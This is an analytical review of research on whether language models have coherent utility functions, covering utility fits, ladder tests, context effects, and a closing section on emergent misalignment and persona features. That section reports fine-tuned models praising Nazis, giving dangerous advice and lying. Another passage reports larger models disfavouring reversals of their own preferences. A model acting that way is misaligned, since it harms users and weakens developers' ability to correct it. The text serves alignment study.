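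An agent that persistently pursues a goal can set itself back by making inconsistent trades. Suppose an agent running a long experiment trades three hours of computing time for a data set, then later trades the data set back, unused, for two hours. Unless it learnt something in between, it has wasted an hour it could have used for its task. If agents kept making such trades while they could see a record of the earlier ones, that would be stronger evidence against the coherence account than contradictory answers about averted deaths are.

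Differences between tasks are harder to interpret. Suppose one customer asks a shopping agent for the cheapest delivery and another asks for the fastest. The agent refuses to pay ten dollars to save a day for the first customer and pays it for the second. Its choice reversed, but it did what each customer asked, so a single utility function that values following instructions would fit both choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6's essay flip may have the same explanation. An agent could therefore pursue each goal persistently and still make choices that vary a good deal with context, and this variation would hardly count against the coherence account.

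Reflection matters most, because Omohundro's argument depends on self-repair. A system's inconsistency would be strong evidence against his claim if the system could notice conflicts among its values and easily remove them, but it is almost no evidence if the system has no way to notice them, however good it is at mathematics. Neither skill at checking proofs nor the trick questions that Ruthenis mentions settle which kind of system a model is, since both concern reasoning and not values. A more direct test is to show a model its own conflicting choices and see what it does.

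The answer could also change without a new kind of model. Ruthenis worried that researchers would correctly conclude that a type of system was safe, then make a small change that removed the reason it was safe, and go on relying on the conclusion. Findings that models are inconsistent could become outdated in the same way. For example, a model with notes that last from one conversation to the next could compare today's choices with last week's, which might make it more consistent. So anyone who states a probability that present models belong to the class should say which test and which setup they mean.

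Humans pass all three tests, at least in part, and Ruthenis regards them as the only known general agents, apart from some groups of humans. So even if he is right to exempt language models, the one kind of general agent we can study is still somewhat inconsistent, as the Allais paradox shows. He can reply that people come close to maximising utility in the situations where they steer the world most effectively, which is roughly what the approximate form of the coherence account requires. The case for expecting much more consistency from AI than from people rests mainly on AI's greater ability to rewrite itself, or on developers rewriting it.

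## Tests of whether a model's choices fit one utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice tests and found that one utility function predicts most of a capable model's choices. In very similar tests, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made some of the same outcomes better or worse by degrees and found that models often picked a better version less frequently than a worse one. Both findings can be right, because a utility function can predict most choices between very different outcomes and still mispredict choices between similar ones.

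### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. These make 124,750 pairs, too many to test them all, so an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about next. It favoured pairs of outcomes it had seldom compared and whose estimated utilities were close. By default it asks about $2N\log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ outcomes, which here is about 9,000, or 7 per cent of the total. Each model answered every question 20 times, ten with each option first.

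Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model, with a mean and a spread for each outcome, to a language model's choices between some pairs of outcomes, then used it to predict the choices for the other pairs. A prediction was right if the outcome with the higher mean was the one the language model had picked more often. The predictions were right 92.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3 per cent of the time for a simulated model that answers A or B at random. So the method doesn't make random choices look predictable, even though it has a thousand parameters to adjust.

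They also drew triples of outcomes at random and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three pairwise preferences in a triple can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cycles.

Gambles are a harder test and bear more directly on the coherence account. The researchers offered models gambles such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, inferred each gamble's utility from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the possible results. The two should be equal for an expected-utility maximiser. The gap was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge (the correlation was −0.87). It also shrank, less regularly, for gambles with no stated probabilities. One example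 is a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should equal the average across the candidates who might win it.

In another test, the models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over from one kind of question to another.

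### What a good fit establishes

An observer can always construct, after the fact, a utility function over complete histories of the world that Shah's twitching creature maximises. The 2025 result is more informative because the researchers assigned utilities only to the stated outcomes. They then checked whether those utilities predicted choices they had held back, a test that a model with no stable ranking would have failed.

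Fitted utilities can score 92 per cent overall and still predict choices between close outcomes poorly. Suppose four fifths of the pairs involve very different outcomes. If the utilities predict 99 per cent of those choices but only 64 per cent of choices in the remaining, close pairs, the total is 92 per cent. Most people would rank a cure for cancer above a coffee mug, but that is little evidence of whether they would choose consistently between two tax policies.

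Tests also need a way to count answers that depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o was offered 3,000 dollars or a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always took the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when the test has no option for it. They therefore average over both orders, which counts such answers as an even split and improves the predictions for many models. This is reasonable, but the example doesn't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. He tells them apart by improving one option slightly, for example from 3,000 dollars to 3,050, and the jump to 10,000 is too large for that.

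The fit also doesn't show where the ranking comes from. More capable models have more similar utilities, and the researchers suspect that this is because developers train them on overlapping text. A model that had learnt what people generally consider good news could therefore produce a fairly orderly ranking without having goals of its own. In some larger models, a linear formula can predict the utilities from the network's internal activity. The order is therefore less likely to be an accident of the fitting procedure, but a network can contain information that doesn't guide its behaviour.

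The researchers tested whether superficial changes matter by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, relabelling the options, and placing the questions after long records of programming work. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. These checks varied the wording and the text before the questions, but the models never had to choose as part of another task, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when writing a school essay.

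Rankings are less reliable when the questions are more open. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* used questions that let a model express either of two values from a list of 3,302, and a program scored which value each answer expressed. A single ranking of values, fitted to each model with a close relative of Thurstone's method, correctly predicted 88.1 per cent of new comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62.4 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would get 50 per cent. How well one ranking fits therefore depends a good deal on the model, and probably on the kind of question too.

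### Ladders with seven tiers

Ajayi and colleagues examined fine-grained comparisons. They reason that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They started with the same collection of outcomes, which they count as 510 rather than 500, and kept those with a property that can vary by degrees, such as the depth of a recession. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which gave seven ordered tiers, T1 to T7, with the original in the middle.

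The final experiment used 100 ladders. The researchers compared every tier with 30 fixed statements about other matters and asked about each pair 20 times, half in each order. This comes to 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and each comparison statement, there are then seven win rates, one per tier, where the win rate $p_t$ is the share of the 20 answers that favoured tier $t$. The curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if

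$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7.$$

Here are two possible curves, the first of which passes:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model picked T5 one time fewer than T4 in 20 answers. Any decrease along a curve, however small, makes it fail. Each model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass.

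The clearest comparison covers three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with reasoning off (the model answers immediately with a letter) and on (it first writes out its thinking).

| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning | Curves that pass | Fit of the closest non-falling curve ($R^2$) | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
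| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |

Across the study's 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 per cent.

The models rarely misjudged which tier was better, so misjudgement does not explain these failures. Choosing between two tiers of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 Standard did so at least 99 per cent of the time. It nearly always preferred T5 to T4 in direct comparisons, but often treated T4 more favourably than T5 when a third statement was involved.

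### When a dip is an inconsistency

Suppose a model picks T4 over comparison statement C, C over T5, and T5 over T4. These choices are inconsistent because they form a cycle, like the one about pizza. A dip in the win rate produces such a cycle when the rate drops from above one half to below it.

A dip in win rate that stays above one half may fit a single utility function with noise. In Thurstone's model, if C has a mean utility of 0 and a spread of 1, T4 a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and T5 a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1.5, the predicted win rates against C are 0.81 for T4 and 0.75 for T5, although T5 has the higher mean utility. But spreads this large would also make direct choices between T4 and T5 close to even, which doesn't match GPT-5.4's 99 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues also report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1. A dip between such values usually crosses one half, so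 many of the failures are probably real cycles.

This result can be reconciled with the 2025 finding of cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triples, because it counts failed curves rather than cyclic triples. Seven tiers and one comparison statement form 21 triples that include the statement, and a curve that fails at one step, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, makes only one of them a cycle. GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning on failed on 41 per cent of curves. If each failure were of this kind, only about 2 per cent of the triples would be cycles. Triples drawn at random from 500 outcomes also contain fewer near neighbours than a ladder does. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that have a fairly good overall ranking and a moderate number of local conflicts.

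Random variation could also cause dips. If a model had a one-half probability of picking each of two neighbouring tiers in any comparison, the higher tier would win fewer of its 20 comparisons than the lower tier about 44 per cent of the time. However, the researchers removed most of this randomness, at least with reasoning off, by using temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives its most probable answer every time, as far as the software allows. Ten repetitions of a question therefore contain little more information than one, so treating them as separate observations overstates the statistical significance of trends.

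### How much of the failure is small dips

The fit column in the table shows how closely the seven win rates match the nearest curve that never falls, with 1 for a perfect match. The failing example above has a fit of 0.997. The average fit over all configurations is 0.932, which suggests that most curves roughly follow the order of the tiers.

But that average includes the curves that passed, which match perfectly. If they all score 1, the failing curves of GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning off must average about 0.80, since 41.3 per cent of the curves passed and the overall mean is 0.880. A curve that rises steadily except for one fall from 0.80 to 0.30 would score about that, but so would a nearly flat curve with a trivial dip. For example, win rates of 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0, 0 and 0.10 give 0.82, although the dip is a single answer in 20. The averages therefore don't show how large the typical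 dip is.

On the same assumption, the Standard version's failing curves average 0.80 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on, and Mini's average 0.85 in both cases. This suggests that reasoning made failures rarer but hardly made the remaining ones milder.

Small dips explain much more of the result for the GLM-4.5 base model, which had only pre-training. Only 10.1 per cent of its curves passed, but its fit was 0.964, so the failing curves must average about 0.96. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so two tiers almost never tie and even a tiny fall counts as a failure. The low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a base model's preferences are much more disordered than a chatbot's.

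Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether the tiers help predict choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. When they compared an answer that favoured the ladder statement with one that went against it, the formula had given the first a higher probability of favouring the statement 91.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the tier labels. So models respond to the tiers, and their failures do not come from choosing at random.

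### Flat curves and ladders written by models

A completely flat curve passes the test because it never falls. This is fair when the comparison statement is far better or far worse than all seven tiers, but a flat curve doesn't show that the model can correctly order tiers that differ only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on passed on 80.1 per cent of curves, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. Significant trends were also less common with reasoning on in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from curves becoming flat, and it would help to know how the scores change when flat curves are excluded.

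The ladders may also cause some failures. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote them. Human reviewers found that 35 ladders needed revision. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each tier was better than the one below it, which cut the set from 146 ladders to 100. The researchers kept ladders whose results on one of the checks were inconclusive. They acknowledge that a model may be practically unable to tell some neighbouring tiers apart, in which case a dip between them reflects a badly made ladder.

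With reasoning on, models passed on 89 per cent of curves about life and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are greater on subjects like freedom and religion. This is plausible and would fit the shard account's picture of separate influences fairly well. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so one or two awkward ladders could produce such a gap.

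### Putting prices on another person's preferences

Answers that fit one utility function should also be consistent about amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for sums of money instead of choices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a short description of what a person wants. In some questions, they asked for the most that person would pay for an item, such as a hotel room. In others, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

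If one utility function in dollars lies behind the answers, the two kinds of question must agree. Let $U(x)$ and $U(y)$ be the most the person would pay for rooms $x$ and $y$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the listed prices. The price of $y$ should then have to change by

$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay at most 200 dollars for the first room and 260 for the second, and the rooms cost 150 and 180. The first room is then priced 50 dollars below the person's limit and the second 80 below, so the second could cost 30 dollars more before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers 5 dollars when asked directly how much more the second could cost, that answer is 25 dollars lower than its estimates imply.

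The researchers tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's wishes for each type of item. They asked every model 300 questions, 15 times each, in a new conversation each time. Then, for each description, they looked for the item utilities that came closest to all the average answers, allowing the utilities to take any values. For five of the models, no utility function could match the answers to within sampling error on any of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four descriptions.

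The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent, or 104 to 247 dollars, for hotels. The hotel questions involved only three rooms, each at several prices, so the difference between hotels and flights may come partly from the design. A model may also treat a high price as a sign of a good room, whereas the method assumes that a room's price doesn't affect what it is worth.

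The largest disagreements were between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, 42 to 88 per cent of these comparisons differed by more than chance would explain. In one to six of the 48 comparisons per model, the preferred offer changed with the kind of question, so a shopping program could recommend a different room depending on how its programmer had phrased the question. Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements here but the largest hotel errors. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes disagreements harder to detect, so the number of significant disagreements is a poor measure of how inconsistent a model is.

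The model is estimating someone else's preferences in these tests, and its estimates could vary with the question even if its own preferences were consistent, just as a travel agent's might when judging what a client would pay for a sea view. Ford and colleagues also have no data from people, whose stated prices depend on how the question is asked too. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about models as advisers than about models' values. Developers have a reason to remove inconsistent prices. Capable models still gave many of them in 2026, but without the same test on older models, this result can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

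### Changes with scale and reasoning

The coherence account predicts a pressure towards consistency but no particular level of it in present models, so whether consistency is rising or falling is more informative than its current level.

The evidence that larger models fit one utility function better is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's MMLU score and how well one utility function predicted its choices. Their models ranged from very small ones, some of which can barely answer exam questions, to the best of 2024. A model that can't parse the options is unlikely to rank them consistently, so at the lower end the trend may reflect reading comprehension more than values.

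All the chat models on the ladders understood the options well enough to order the tiers directly, and size made no clear difference among them. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger Standard version. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0 per cent of curves with reasoning off, about as many as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning on. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate, and Ajayi and colleagues speculate that this training may itself produce more consistent values. Together, the two studies suggest that consistency rises with capability until a model understands the questions well, and that further gains from scale are uncertain.

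The evidence on reasoning is somewhat better. Reasoning raised the share of passing curves by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for Standard. The gains were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent) and Nemotron-3-Super (from 71.9 to 74.0). For GLM-4.5-Hybrid, the share fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Reasoning therefore raised the share for five of the six models, three of them from one family. The coherence account predicts such gains, but the shard account can explain them too, since a model that writes out its thoughts may bring up the same considerations each time, whatever the comparison statement. Neither explanation predicts the fall in GLM's score.

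Longer reasoning can also make a model's behaviour more erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a systematic part, which is the same on every attempt, and a random part, which varies between attempts. They found that the random share rises with the length of the reasoning, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. However, allowing models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share in most cases. In a family of models of different sizes, the random share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. The random share can rise even when random error falls. If the systematic part falls from 8 to 2 and the random part from 4 to 2, the random share goes from a third to a half. The study mostly measured errors against correct answers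 to exam questions and tests of computer code, not against a model's own preferences, and random scatter around one utility function is not an inconsistency in the sense used here, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that longer thinking makes a model steadier.

One trend in the 2025 study may count against the coherence account. Mazeika and colleagues offered models 1,000 dollars now or a different sum up to five years later. The more capable the model, the better its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount this way too, and it can make them reverse a choice as the payments get closer. Suppose an agent divides any payment by $1 + 0.1n$, where $n$ is the delay in months. It values 1,300 dollars in six months at 812 dollars today, so it takes 1,000 dollars now. If both payments are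 moved five years further away, it values the larger at 171 dollars and the smaller at 143, so it chooses to wait for the larger one. Five years later it will want to switch, and it may pay to do so. With exponential discounting, where the value falls by the same percentage every month, this reversal never happens.

The experiment didn't test for such a change of mind, because every choice included an immediate payment. An agent could also discount hyperbolically and stay consistent if the value it gave each calendar date stayed fixed. Still, if more capable models do discount from the moment of choice, they are acquiring a well-known human inconsistency, probably from human text.

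### Showing a model its own conflicting choices

Even with reasoning on, a model in these tests can't see its earlier choices, such as picking T4 over C, so it can't notice when they conflict with later ones. The tests therefore don't show whether it would correct inconsistencies in its own preferences, as Omohundro's argument requires.

A more direct test would start from a cycle that a model has produced. Researchers would show the model its three answers (T4 over C, C over T5, and T5 over T4) and ask whether it wants to change any of them. Then they would ask the same questions in new conversations, where the model has only its own note about the decision. As a control, they would also need to question it about three answers that don't conflict, because some models change an answer just because someone challenges it.

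If the model changed the same answer on every run, kept to the change later, and applied it to similar cases such as T6, that would support the coherence account. If it changed a different answer on each run, every change would remove the cycle, but there would be no sign that one utility function guided the changes. The model might also keep all three answers after identifying the conflict, as people often do with the Allais paradox. That would count against the coherence account mainly if the conflict made the model lose something it valued.

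Mazeika and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence about whether models would accept such changes. They asked models to rank outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models tended to rank these outcomes lower when the preference was strong. This resembles an old prediction that advanced agents will protect their goals, but the reversals were hypothetical and the preferences were clear. A model could object to such reversals and still be willing to settle a comparison on which its answers conflict.

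Lasting changes to a model's preferences currently come from developers. The same researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. On questions outside the training set, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open-ended questions, the share of its answers that matched its highest-utility option fell slightly, from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. So developers can replace much of a model's ranking without making the model act on it more reliably.

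Ajayi and colleagues suggest also using their ladders in training, by rewarding models for consistent choices. This would probably make models more consistent on the ladders. But the reward would have to require more than strict monotonicity, because a model that ignored the tiers and gave the same answer for all seven would score perfectly on that measure.

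## Tests of context-dependence and its link to training

Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes in small steps and kept the context of the question the same. Trhlik and colleagues, whose study found Claude Sonnet 4.6's essay flip, kept the options fixed and changed the task in which the model had to choose.

### How far the task moves a model's choices

The researchers used five settings: the bare question and the four writing tasks (news article, Reddit post, school essay and video diary script). They didn't tell the model to be somebody else in any of them. Besides Claude, they tested two of Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Mistral Small 4, and collected more than 1.2 million choices in total.

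In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which of two countries has better vibes or cooler people. The other two asked which country is more democratic and where people live longer. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings. Of these 300 tests, 111 (37 per cent) found a significant difference. Chance would produce about 15 at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

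They used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether smaller changes had as much effect. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, made one in 8 of 150 tests, about as many as expected by chance. Changing the task made one in 22 of 60.

The shifts also went in the same direction in all five models, which ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a video diary script and lower than usual when given only the question. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by 1.9 places between settings on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 on the two factual questions.

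Claude was the most sensitive model, with significant differences in 33 of 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Oddly, Claude's answers changed significantly in a larger share of tests on factual questions (14 of 20) than on matters of taste (19 of 40). This is probably because even a small shift, such as one between two countries with similar life expectancies, can be statistically significant when a model's answers hardly vary between repetitions.

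In the second experiment, which included the essay flip, the broad order of the 50 outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings (1 would mean identical rankings). Individual outcomes could still move, since the correlation would be about 0.96 even if every outcome moved four places. They moved about 2.5 places on average, and 61 per cent moved significantly between at least two settings. Nuclear war and other world events mostly stayed in place. Outcomes about animals and human lives moved most, perhaps because many of them are close together. For example, the 14 about human lives differ only in the region and in whether someone averts a death or adds a year of life.

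Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across the five settings than the outcomes' ranks did. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every setting and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest, compared with 1.89 times for human life against a large sum of money.

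These figures somewhat overstate the instability. Noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Ratios also become erratic when the utility in the denominator is near zero. If that utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, every ratio that divides by it halves, but in Thurstone's model with spreads of 1, the probability of a given choice changes by at most about three percentage points. Near-zero denominators probably explain why the ratio shifted more than 150-fold for 5 per cent of Mistral's pairs. The medians are more reliable, and a shift by a factor of about two is still large for a supposedly fixed exchange rate.

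### Four explanations

At least four things could make a model choose differently in different settings:

- The model has context-bound values, and each setting activates different ones.
- The prompt selects a role or persona, and the model chooses as that character would.
- The differences are noise.
- The model has one stable utility function, and the situations really differ.

One utility function can produce opposite choices in different contexts. Suppose a doctor has to tell somebody about a tumour, either bluntly or gently, and the doctor's utility is how much the listener takes in minus the distress caused. A colleague takes in 10 units from the blunt version and 6 from the gentle one, without distress in either case. A patient takes in 7 units from the blunt version and suffers 5 units of distress, but takes in 6 from the gentle version and suffers only 1. The doctor is therefore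 blunt with the colleague (10 against 6) and gentle with the patient (5 against 2). The doctor's values are the same in both conversations, so nobody could exploit the difference in behaviour by offering the doctor a series of trades.

The same may be true of Claude's essay flip. One could test this by telling the model, in every setting, that the chosen outcome will really happen regardless of the text. The flip should mostly disappear if the model believed this and had one utility function over such outcomes, but it should remain if the essay activated a different value or character.

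Context-bound values and personas are harder to tell apart. A persona brings a whole set of attitudes with it. If an essay prompt makes the model write as an earnest pupil, its choices should shift towards the pupil's on every subject, including those unrelated to school. A shard should affect only the choices it learnt to influence. In video diaries, all five models shift towards the Global South. This fits personas fairly well, because the models were presumably trained on similar writing by people who make such videos. Shards could explain the shift if four developers had rewarded similar things, which is possible but less obvious.

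Trhlik and colleagues suspect that pre-training causes the effects, because they appear in models from three countries and in two kinds of network. This is some evidence for pre-training, but all five models also went through later training, which could have caused the effects instead.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

If a model's ranking of outcomes guides its behaviour, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9 per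 cent for every model and domain, so the preferences were very consistent by the standard of a forced-choice test.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

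The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the result, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The models did no better work when it could save 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated prize.

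The models did write better when the prompt stressed that the competition mattered and that they had to perform well. That text won 76.8 per cent of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the text won 40.5 per cent of the time against text written with no sponsor. Measured from 50 per cent, the largest effect of preferred outcomes that fits the interval is 3.6 points, about an eighth of the effect of asking for more effort.

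Noise can't explain this contrast, because the same judges detected the other effects. A single utility function could explain it if the models treated the sponsor as fictional, but the harmful offers should then have mattered only if developers had trained the models to hold back whenever a harmful cause appears, even in a fictional offer. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models against. The role instruction fits the persona explanation, since a world-class essayist writes better than a skilled one.

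The idea that values are bound to context also fits the evidence. Developers have presumably rewarded models for following instructions and avoiding harm, but not for writing better when pandas are at stake. This fit would be more impressive if someone had predicted in advance which cues would work.

For the coherence account, the result mainly changes how to interpret a good utility fit. An agent that maximises expected utility acts to bring about what it prefers. These models had orderly preferences but didn't use their writing to serve them, so they are less likely to be such agents already. The result isn't evidence that more capable, reflective agents would behave the same way. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the newest frontier models, and they cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals did follow their preferences.

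### Principles, scenarios and longer answers

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models about 23 general principles and then gave them concrete scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is $|0.5 - 0.9| = 0.4$. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Much of this isn't inconsistency, because a model with a single utility function could answer the general question and the scenario differently. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose partners. In the matching scenario, the model is a man called Peter who has to choose between two women, and Peter can differ from most people. Another principle is about sacrificing one life to save five, but in one of its scenarios the car would hit two people to save five.

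Gu and colleagues also noticed that a model given the general question and the scenario in one conversation often stays consistent with its first answer. They avoided this by starting a new conversation each time. This consistency is weak evidence that models would repair their inconsistencies if shown them, because any text predictor tends to continue in line with earlier text.

The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas to estimate the weight small open models gave to each of 301 values, once from short decisions and once from the order in which the models presented 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two estimates correlated only weakly, and alignment training modestly improved their consistency. But the order of arguments is a rough measure of what a model values, and another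 model had to label the values in each argument, so measurement error alone would weaken the correlation.

| Result | Context-bound values | Persona | Noise | One utility function, different situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writing task changes country rankings and exchange rates | Predict it | Predicts it | Explains a small part | Predicts it if the model chooses what suits the text |
| Preferred outcomes don't improve writing | Fit it afterwards | Fits it | Doesn't explain why other cues worked | Fits only if the model disbelieves the offer |
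| Choices in scenarios depart from stated principles | Predict it | Predicts it where the scenario assigns a role | Explains some of it | Predicts much of it |
| Short and long answers give different value rankings | Predict it | Fits it weakly | Explains some of it | Fits if longer answers serve another purpose |

Context-bound values fit well in every row of the table, but personas also fit well in most rows. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need experiments in which they control the training and can check whether the contexts where a value appears depend on that training.

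### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known experiment of this kind seems at first to go against the shard account. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

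As controls, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned. So producing insecure code wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

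Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, with 5,400 examples per subject. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were then misaligned. After training on good advice about the same subjects, the rate was at most 0.42 per cent.

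On a simple reading, this counts against separate context-bound values. If training strengthens an influence that is active only in situations like the rewarded ones, training on insecure code shouldn't change what a model says about Nazis. A broad change fits better with a general disposition that training can move as a whole. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, strengthens this reading. It reports that models can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but that the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it fits the training data better for a given size of change, and more robust to small disturbances. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum summary of the work, adds that the narrow solution became the general one when the researchers removed a penalty that had kept the model close to its original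 behaviour and continued training on the same data.

A defender of the shard account can reply that training reinforced a value that was already broadly active. If a readiness to harm the user helped produce the insecure code, training would strengthen that readiness, which is usually triggered by a user wanting something, as happens in nearly every conversation. The reply also explains the teaching control, where users asked for insecure code, because a model needs no ill will to provide it on request.

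This reply could explain almost any result after the fact. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts didn't predict emergent misalignment, and there is no sign that shard theory would have helped them. The reply becomes testable only if researchers can find the broad influence inside the network and show that it existed before the narrow training.

### Looking for the persona

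Researchers have found something of this sort, although they call it a persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. Some features corresponded to misaligned characters, and one for a "toxic persona" had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Researchers could sometimes tell from this feature that a training procedure would cause misalignment before it showed in the model's sampled answers. A little fine-tuning on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

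Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on the conditional-misalignment study, favours a similar explanation. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's idea of the character it is playing. An assistant that slips security holes into people's code is a bad character, so a model playing that character also behaves badly in other ways.

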